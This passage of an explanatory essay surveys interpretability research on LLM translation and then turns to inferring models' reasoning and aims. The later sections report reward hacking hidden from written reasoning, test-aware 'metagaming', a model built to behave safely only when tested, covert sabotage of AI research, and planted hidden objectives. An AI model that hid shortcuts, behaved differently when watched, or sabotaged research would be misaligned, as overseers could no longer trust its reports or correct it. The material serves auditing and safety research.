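These maps depend partly on the method. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to the model Zhang and colleagues had studied, and classified four of Zhang's top five heads for English to Chinese as language heads. The head that Zhang and colleagues had found most important had almost no effect in the new test. Other researchers had identified heads that align each output word with its source word, but none appeared in either group. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) does find such heads in a Gemma model. It selects eight per language pair, mostly in the later layers, and uses them in live speech translation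 to tell when a drafted word relies on speech that has not yet arrived. Their function resembles word alignment in phrase-based translation, but only about 17% of their attention falls on source words.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found a similar split in models that process images, with no source text involved. A model was asked to name the shape in a picture and answered in the language of the question. Copying the outputs of one group of heads from a run with a different picture and language changed the shape it named in 82% of cases and never changed the language. Copying the outputs of 16 other heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. For both groups, copying from the same number of random heads had no effect. Since the concept came from a picture, the machinery that puts it into a language cannot be specific to translation.

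### Word order before words

*Das grüne Auto* becomes *la voiture verte* in French, with the adjective after the noun. A transfer system has an explicit rule for this. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses activation patching to test whether LLMs also determine word order separately. In its main example, Llama 3 is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached the word after *la*. The experiment inserts vectors copied from a run in which the model translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first.

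| Layer replaced | Next word | Taken from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

From layer 14, the model has adopted Dutch word order but not yet Dutch words, so it is about to write a French adjective where French requires a noun. Results from the logit lens are consistent with this. When Llama 3 translates German *den roten Apfel* into French, its middle layers rank the English word "apple" above "red", so the words are English but already in French order. This is also evidence against a literal pivot through English, which would put "red" first.

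The study covered three models and three constructions: adjectives and nouns, the order of verb and object, and modal verbs such as "has to". In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order came first, then language, then concept. In the ninth, word order and language changed together. In Llama 3 and Aya, a single attention head influenced word order unusually strongly. Replacing its state with its average from a language with the same word order made little difference, but using the average from a language with a different order shifted the prediction.

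However, the effects on word order were small. When a word matched the other run only in order, patching raised its probability by at most 0.10 on average, and by almost nothing in the third model, mGPT. The probability of a word that matched in order, language and concept rose by as much as 0.65. The sentences were short and artificial, and a check on natural text used only 27 sentences. "Word order" here means a choice between two words, so the head might select which source word to translate next without representing anything as general as a noun phrase.

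### The same heads for every language pair

An interlingua should make each language's contribution independent of its partner. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this on the scores of two LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They fitted the equation

BLEU(S → T) ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

where μ is the average score, α_S depends only on the source language S and β_T only on the target language T. This explained 93% of the variation among language pairs for Llama and 88% for Aya, leaving little for a special talent for particular pairs. The fit is what an interlingua predicts, but a system that translated everything through English would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

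Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head favoured a correct translation in 56 translation directions among eight languages. Some heads were in the top 20 for all 56, and their effects nearly always had the same sign. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language reduced BLEU by about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language, but affected their grammaticality judgments less. The heads therefore matter for other tasks besides translation, though more for some than for others.

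In their last experiment, they gave two models extra training in Xhosa, a South African language, using either Xhosa sentences paired with English translations or text without translations, mostly in Xhosa.

| Xhosa to English, BLEU | Before | Unpaired text | Paired translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| TinyAya 3B | 23.5 | 26.6 | 27.8 |

Unpaired text brought 99% of the improvement for Llama and 73% for TinyAya. This is the advantage Hutchins described for an interlingua, which needs no separate system for each language pair. The models had already acquired their multilingual representations, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that acquiring them may have required translations in the original training text. They also expect that LLMs have translation-specific mechanisms alongside the shared one.

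### Which categories the networks use

Researchers have established much more about what translators represent than about what they do with it:

| Category | Evidence that it is present | Evidence that it affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive voice | Probes | Not from the probes alone |
| Phrase types | Probes | Not from the probes alone |
| Grammatical relations | Attention patterns | Indirect: these heads survive pruning |
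| Tense, number and gender | Probes, neurons, sparse features | Changing them can change the translation |
| Target word order | Logit lens, patching | Small but consistent effects |
| Output language | Logit lens, patching | Large effects |
| Concept behind a simple word | Logit lens, patching | Large effects |

Even when researchers both read a model's internal features and intervene on them, the information that is easiest to read may not determine the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examined how a model distinguishes closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish. In layers 24 and 25, fifty sparse features captured more than 90% of the difference between them, but intervening there at the last token did not control the output language. At layer 15, where an intervention could switch the output to English, the same number of features captured only about half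 of the relevant difference.

A trained translator thus has counterparts to several parts of the linguists' pipeline, but they are organised differently. It distinguishes grammatical categories, sets a word order suited to the target language and represents a concept separately from the word for it. Apertium chooses the English words and then rearranges them, whereas the LLMs in the patching experiments settled the word order before choosing a word. Apertium also runs its stages once per sentence, while an LLM runs all its layers for every token it writes, with the vectors from earlier tokens still available. Attention heads that help with translation also help with other tasks.

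Researchers have not yet established a counterpart in neural translators to the pipeline's handling of *der Frau*. *Separating Syntax from Language* did not test grammatical case or long-distance dependencies, and warns that these may rely on other mechanisms. Researchers therefore understand how these networks order adjectives and nouns better than how they determine that the woman receives the book.

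## How far internal evidence settles the mechanism

Several algorithms can produce the same translations, and several accounts of a network's internal workings can fit the same internal measurements. But experiments on the network's internal states rule out far more accounts than its translations do. How many they rule out depends on whether researchers only read those states or also change them, and on how freely they can interpret the results.

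### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can recognise German datives with 97% accuracy even if the translator does not use that information. The probe may also have learned to identify datives itself from something simpler in the vectors, such as which word each vector represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offered a check on the second possibility. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "book" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Nothing about English would lead ELMo to represent these invented labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

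selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the one with a large hidden layer could memorise almost anything, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

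*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for rewarding pure memorisation, because they give a word like "love" the same label everywhere even though it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Researchers now also design controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will lead a model to the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. However, all 50 probes beat controls trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

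Comparisons between language models and brains need similar care. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) examined 146 cases in which a model's vectors might match brain recordings. Controls such as random vectors or shifted timing could explain all of them.

A control task cannot show that a network uses the information a probe finds. If one entry in a vector encodes grammatical case but every weight leading out of it is zero, a probe can still recover the case perfectly, even though that entry cannot affect the translation.

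### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and changes the variables and their matching parts in corresponding ways. The algorithm describes the network if these changes always produce matching outputs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, S = x + y and w = z, and outputs S + w. The hypothesis is that the network stores S at location L₁ and w at location L₂.

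Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6) and copies the state at L₁ into the first run, which is the activation patching that researchers have used on translators. In the algorithm, the same change makes S equal to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis about L₁ requires

A(a, with S from a′) = N(a, with L₁ from a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′, where A is the algorithm's output and N the network's. A matching condition applies to w and L₂.

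An output of 12 would not be enough, however. A network that first adds y and z and stores that sum at L₁ would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Copying from (4, 6, 9) instead would tell the two apart:

| What L₁ contains | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that later steps use | 6 | 6 |

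Networks of all four kinds could add every set of three digits correctly, so the 1,000 possible ordinary tests could not distinguish them. Copying a state from the network's run on any input into its run on any other gives a million tests of L₁ alone. These tests still have inputs and outputs, but they apply to part of the network and create combinations of internal states that no ordinary input would produce, so they can distinguish algorithms that are only weakly equivalent. For example, removing the slot that a top-down parser holds open for the prefix of *aufhören* should change its translation from "stop" to "hear", while a bottom-up parser has no such slot at that point.

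Few real networks match an algorithm on every intervention. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matching interventions that have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

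Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT trained to judge how two sentences are related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The model was right 88% of the time. They compared it with an algorithm that first relates the corresponding phrases and then combines the results. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found a place in BERT that behaved as predicted on a substantial group of examples. A network with 46% accuracy matched the algorithm on much smaller groups.

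In the same network, probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases in nearly all the locations examined, even after a correction for selectivity. But interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the right way.

### When the matching does the work

Overly permissive rules for matching variables with parts of a network can undermine this standard. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated.

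They also tested this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, which an untrained model cannot do. Interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100% when the matching between the algorithm and the model's internal states was flexible enough. The matching had supplied the algorithm, much as a large probe can memorise random tags.

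Allowing only linear matchings avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple matching that may miss a mechanism the network uses and a complicated one that may show a mechanism it doesn't use. They found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the matching could be, so the complexity required may itself be evidence.

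Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks. If any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, almost anything can count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest examining such questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. A researcher could fit the mapping on one set of sentences, hold it fixed, and test whether it predicts the effects of interventions on sentences of a different kind. A mapping that fit only the first set would probably fail.

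### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either.

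The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit was consistent with an average of about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matchings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or which parts of the network carried it out.

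Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four tasks.

Some of this variety is unimportant. For instance, adding an idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a different circuit. But such differences don't explain perfect matches with two different algorithms. It is less clear how much the result applies to a translator, which must do many things with the same weights and so may have less room for alternatives.

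### Circuits in language models

Experiments on pretrained language models also find alternatives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that require two steps. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar" but requires identifying Simba first. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba".

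Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to make it prefer "Simba"; in two others, the smallest effective subsets had seven and eight. For some questions, either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group changed in the first model, and for 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 in the others. An intervention can therefore show that a group of neurons affects the answer without showing that the model needs that group to produce it.

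The kind of intervention matters too. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals changed nothing. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

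Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the text. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect real differences, they trained small networks to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The method correctly separated the two mechanisms.

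Circuits for the same task are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers have to test circuits on one another's inputs before treating them as one mechanism or several.

### Comparing two models without interpreting them

Testing whether two networks share an explanation may be easier than identifying the explanation itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to do this without first describing the algorithm. The test is based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

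The test makes variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a network's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times in n rounds that the variant is at least as similar, then

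congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When both networks use the same algorithm, the variant wins about half the comparisons, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. When they use different algorithms, the variant should nearly always win, so s/n is close to 2 and congruity is close to 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known algorithms, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

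They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing the sentence about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But models in a family also share their general design and much of their training, which could make their vectors similar for other reasons. For these models, the test also relied on the circuits found earlier, so the problem of choosing a circuit partly remains.

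### The same picture from differently organised networks

Two networks can differ in more than their algorithms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's entire input-output function.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred picture-drawing networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and one of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to draw the same skull, using the usual method of gradually reducing its errors. The two pictures looked identical.

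In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features of the skull image such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. The trained network had no clear symmetry until its last layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network represents one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

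The difference could matter when a network has to learn something new or handle cases that were rare in training, though not if the network only ever has to draw that skull. For instance, a translator with a separate mechanism for the dative after each common verb might fail on an unfamiliar verb.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that LLMs have such fractures, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but its answers could not show whether it had learned a single way of adding or only covered more cases. They also accept that training on many skulls instead of one might unify the representation. The grammatical features that LLMs share across languages suggest that large networks do unify some things.

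### Does there have to be one explanation?

Some descriptions differ without conflicting. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that takes two pairs of binary digits. One description is that it first checks whether each pair matches, then outputs whether the two results are the same. Another description has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer. Each description's variables can be calculated from the other's, so both can be true of the same system. However, different changes count as basic operations in each description, which matters for strong equivalence.

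Many of the explanations for the XOR network are incompatible accounts at the same level of description. Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists in some fields accept such conflicts. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The researchers also allow that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, but meeting that standard doesn't make all the rival explanations true.

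Stricter criteria could rule out some of the rival explanations. Researchers who tested a preference for the simplest explanation found that it still left more than one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for circuits and shows how simple searches can keep unnecessary components. In one example, a network computes u − v + w, where u, v and w all equal the input x when x is between 0 and 1. Removing any one component changes the output, so a search that removes them one at a time keeps all three. But u and v cancel out, so w alone gives the right answer. A proof that no smaller circuit works would rule out such unnecessary components, although several circuits of the same minimum size might remain.

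New interventions can also distinguish between explanations that fit the results of all earlier ones. Suppose one explanation is that a translator identifies the receiver in *Ich habe der Frau das Buch gegeben* by grammatical case, and another is that it chooses the only other person mentioned. A researcher could take the internal state for *die Frau* from a sentence in which she is the direct object and copy it into this one. The translation should stop treating the woman as the receiver if later steps rely on case, and stay the same if they rely on her being a person. Either result would count against one of the explanations, but an explanation nobody had proposed might also predict it.

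## Inferring a model's reasoning and aims from its behaviour

Unlike Apertium, an LLM can comment on its own translations. These comments are more output from the same network, though people often take them as reports of how the model produced the translation. In the 2025 tests, one English–Russian system produced an invented fact about Russian usage to support a wrong verb form. Researchers have compared a model's explanation of how it did a simple sum with the steps they found inside the model.

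### A sum and its explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The model answered 95, and when asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The circuit they found had no carrying step. Two paths ran in parallel and met near the end:

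1. An approximate path took in the rough size of the two numbers and arrived at a total somewhere near 92.
2. A last-digit path responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and produced "ends in 5".
3. Later features combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

In simplified form, if r is the rough total and d the last digit, the answer is the number ending in d that is closest to r. This is correct whenever r is less than 5 away from the true sum. Here 95 is 3 away from 92 and 85 is 7 away, so the rough total makes the tens digit 9 rather than 8, as the carried 1 does in the school method.

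The two methods can even make the same mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would the network if its rough total slipped to 88. Over many sums the errors would differ, because forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low and only affects sums that need a carry, while an inaccurate rough total can make the answer too high or too low on any sum. A tester with enough wrong answers might therefore have doubted the model's explanation without examining its internal workings.

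Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn its own method for doing it. On that account, the explanation is a good imitation of a textbook, and nothing indicates an attempt to deceive. The circuit is also an interpretation, with the limits of all circuit explanations. The result concerns a sum that the model answered at once. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, the later digits could have depended on the earlier ones, and the school method might have produced the answer.

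### Written reasoning under a penalty

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more likely to describe the mechanism than an explanation given afterwards, because it is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. But the answer can also depend on factors that the text omits, and training can change how much the text omits.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut, often called a reward hack, is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The run did not contribute to any released model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &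 Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | 26% more frequent |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure measures what the model says, not how many shortcuts it took, so it can't show on its own that the penalty worked. The second is closer to measuring what the model does, although a solution can have such features without being a shortcut. The third is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the answers, so it could have risen even if the total number of shortcuts had fallen.

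Openly discussed shortcuts may also have fallen by much less than 61%. Suppose the features in the second row track shortcuts exactly, so that every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80, or only 10%. The terms could still become much rarer if the model mentioned a shortcut once where it used to mention it several times.

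In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in larger models. The comparison is not evidence that the model planned to hide anything, because training favours whatever text avoids the penalty, and that alone can change the wording.

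As a result, reasoning that did not mention a shortcut became weaker evidence of an honest solution. If honest solutions never mention shortcuts, an honest solution was about nine times as likely as a shortcut to come with such reasoning at the start (1/0.112), but less than three times as likely at the end (1/0.364). An explicit mention still revealed a shortcut, and nearly two-thirds of shortcuts still came with one. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

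Testers rely heavily on that text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with deliberately planted biases, which an auditing agent tried to discover. For each model, the researchers measured how often its reasoning openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the agent's success when the agent could only prompt the model and read the replies. The obvious explanation is that the agent read about the biases in those replies, though some biases may be easier both to state and to find. This kind of audit would probably do worse on a model that had learned not to mention its bias.

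### A theorem about alignment tests

A model's aims are harder to establish than how it does a sum, because an aim concerns what the model would do in untested situations. Roughly, a system is aligned if its aims match those its developers or users intend. Companies check this largely by observing models in test situations, but models increasingly take the test into account. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the model's scenario, and observed an increase in it across alignment tests, capability tests and games.

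Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under certain conditions no such test can identify a model's alignment. A hypothesis θ about the model specifies how it would act in every possible interaction. It gives a probability π_θ(a | h, z) for each action a, where h is the interaction so far and z is any cue that is correlated with being tested, such as a standard opening to the prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

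1. The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behaviour depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour throughout the tested set but different behaviour outside it.

Then no test confined to that set can distinguish θ from θ′. The proof writes out the probability of a test conversation, in which oᵢ is the tester's i-th message, aᵢ is the reply and E is the test setting:

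P_θ(hₜ) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz

The first two factors describe the test, so they are the same under both hypotheses. The third is the same by assumption 3. Each possible result therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, so the likelihood ratio is always 1.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which can hold even for a system that can't recognise tests. Kripke's "plus" and "quus" satisfy it, since they agree on every sum tried so far. Recognition matters for a different reason, which is that it can make a sample unrepresentative of real use. A random sample normally supports a conclusion about the untested cases, but not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Running more tests with the same cue doesn't solve this.

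Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. The first agent always avoids lava, while the second takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. Across 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

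A second demonstration uses a small Llama model, trained to output "refuse" when its instructions signalled a test and "comply" when they signalled real use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, but it relied on the exact wording of the signals. On 2,880 prompts with reworded signals, the model gave the intended label only 459 times, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label. Rewording the test signals would still not have revealed that the model would comply in real use, since none of the 1,440 reworded test prompts made it output "comply". Both demonstrations were built to behave this way, so they show that such systems are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

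### What behavioural tests can still establish

Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for tests, which can find failures and put bounds on a model's behaviour in the conditions they sample. For many decisions, that is most of what a developer needs. A company that uses a model only to translate its appliance manuals, and tests it on a random sample of them, doesn't need to know how the model would behave in other uses.

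Making tests resemble real use also limits how far the two kinds of behaviour can diverge. Let I be the mutual information between everything the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how well its observations give the test away. If V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, then

V ≤ √(2I)

With I = 0.005 (in natural units), no kind of action can be more than ten percentage points more likely in use than in the tests. With I = 0, the probabilities must be equal. If the model can always tell tests from use, I is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. I is hard to know because it includes the effect of cues that the testers overlooked. An increase of ten percentage points is also large when the action is catastrophic.

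Varied tests help by excluding simple hypotheses. A few layouts without guardrails would have exposed the reckless agent. As with the shortcuts for *aufhören*, each test that varies another cue rules out the hypotheses that depended on it. A policy that passes every test but behaves differently in real use must rely on a cue present in all the tests and absent from real use. The theorem proves only that such a policy is possible, not how probable it is. A tester may reasonably consider an elaborate conditional policy less likely than a plain one, at least if nothing in training would have rewarded the elaborate one.

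Tests provide weaker evidence when they are meant to show that a model cannot do something. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the distinctions a system draws. If a translator gives different English for two sentences that differ only in *der Frau* and *die Frau*, it must distinguish them somehow. If it gives the same English for both, it may be unable to tell them apart or may be ignoring the difference. A model that draws every distinction its examiner draws, and knows which ones those are, can answer as though it drew only those. Mahran concludes that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The proof does not show whether a real model could work out such an imitation.

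Concealment is harder when an examiner uses more than one kind of observation. According to Mahran, a model that controls its written reasoning can hide only what the other observations also miss, provided the examiner checks them all against each other. Google found the silent shortcuts this way, by comparing the solutions with the reasoning.

Researchers who study models' motives also combine evidence. Anthropic found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. A model might do something harmful because it missed the harm or because it recognised the harm and went ahead, and the two call for different safeguards. To tell which had happened, the researchers considered what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which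 they treated with caution), and whether the behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed part of the situation. Changes in behaviour are the most informative evidence, because the two explanations predict different changes. For instance, if a model stops the harmful action once its instructions spell out the harm, it had probably missed the harm before.

### An audit for a hidden objective

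In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could discover an aim they did not know about. They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others from the documents that its training had never rewarded. A collection of rewarded habits would not predict that, so in this case behaviour gave evidence of a general aim to people who already knew what to look for.

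Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not discover the objective.

The comparison favours wider access, but it does not show that looking inside the network made the difference. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A team could learn a great deal by searching those documents, without interpreting the network's activations. One team's failure also does not establish that prompting was bound to fail.

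*AuditBench* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using an AI agent to investigate 56 language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked from the outside, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not improve the agent's results, so part of the difficulty was in using the evidence. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made the audits harder.
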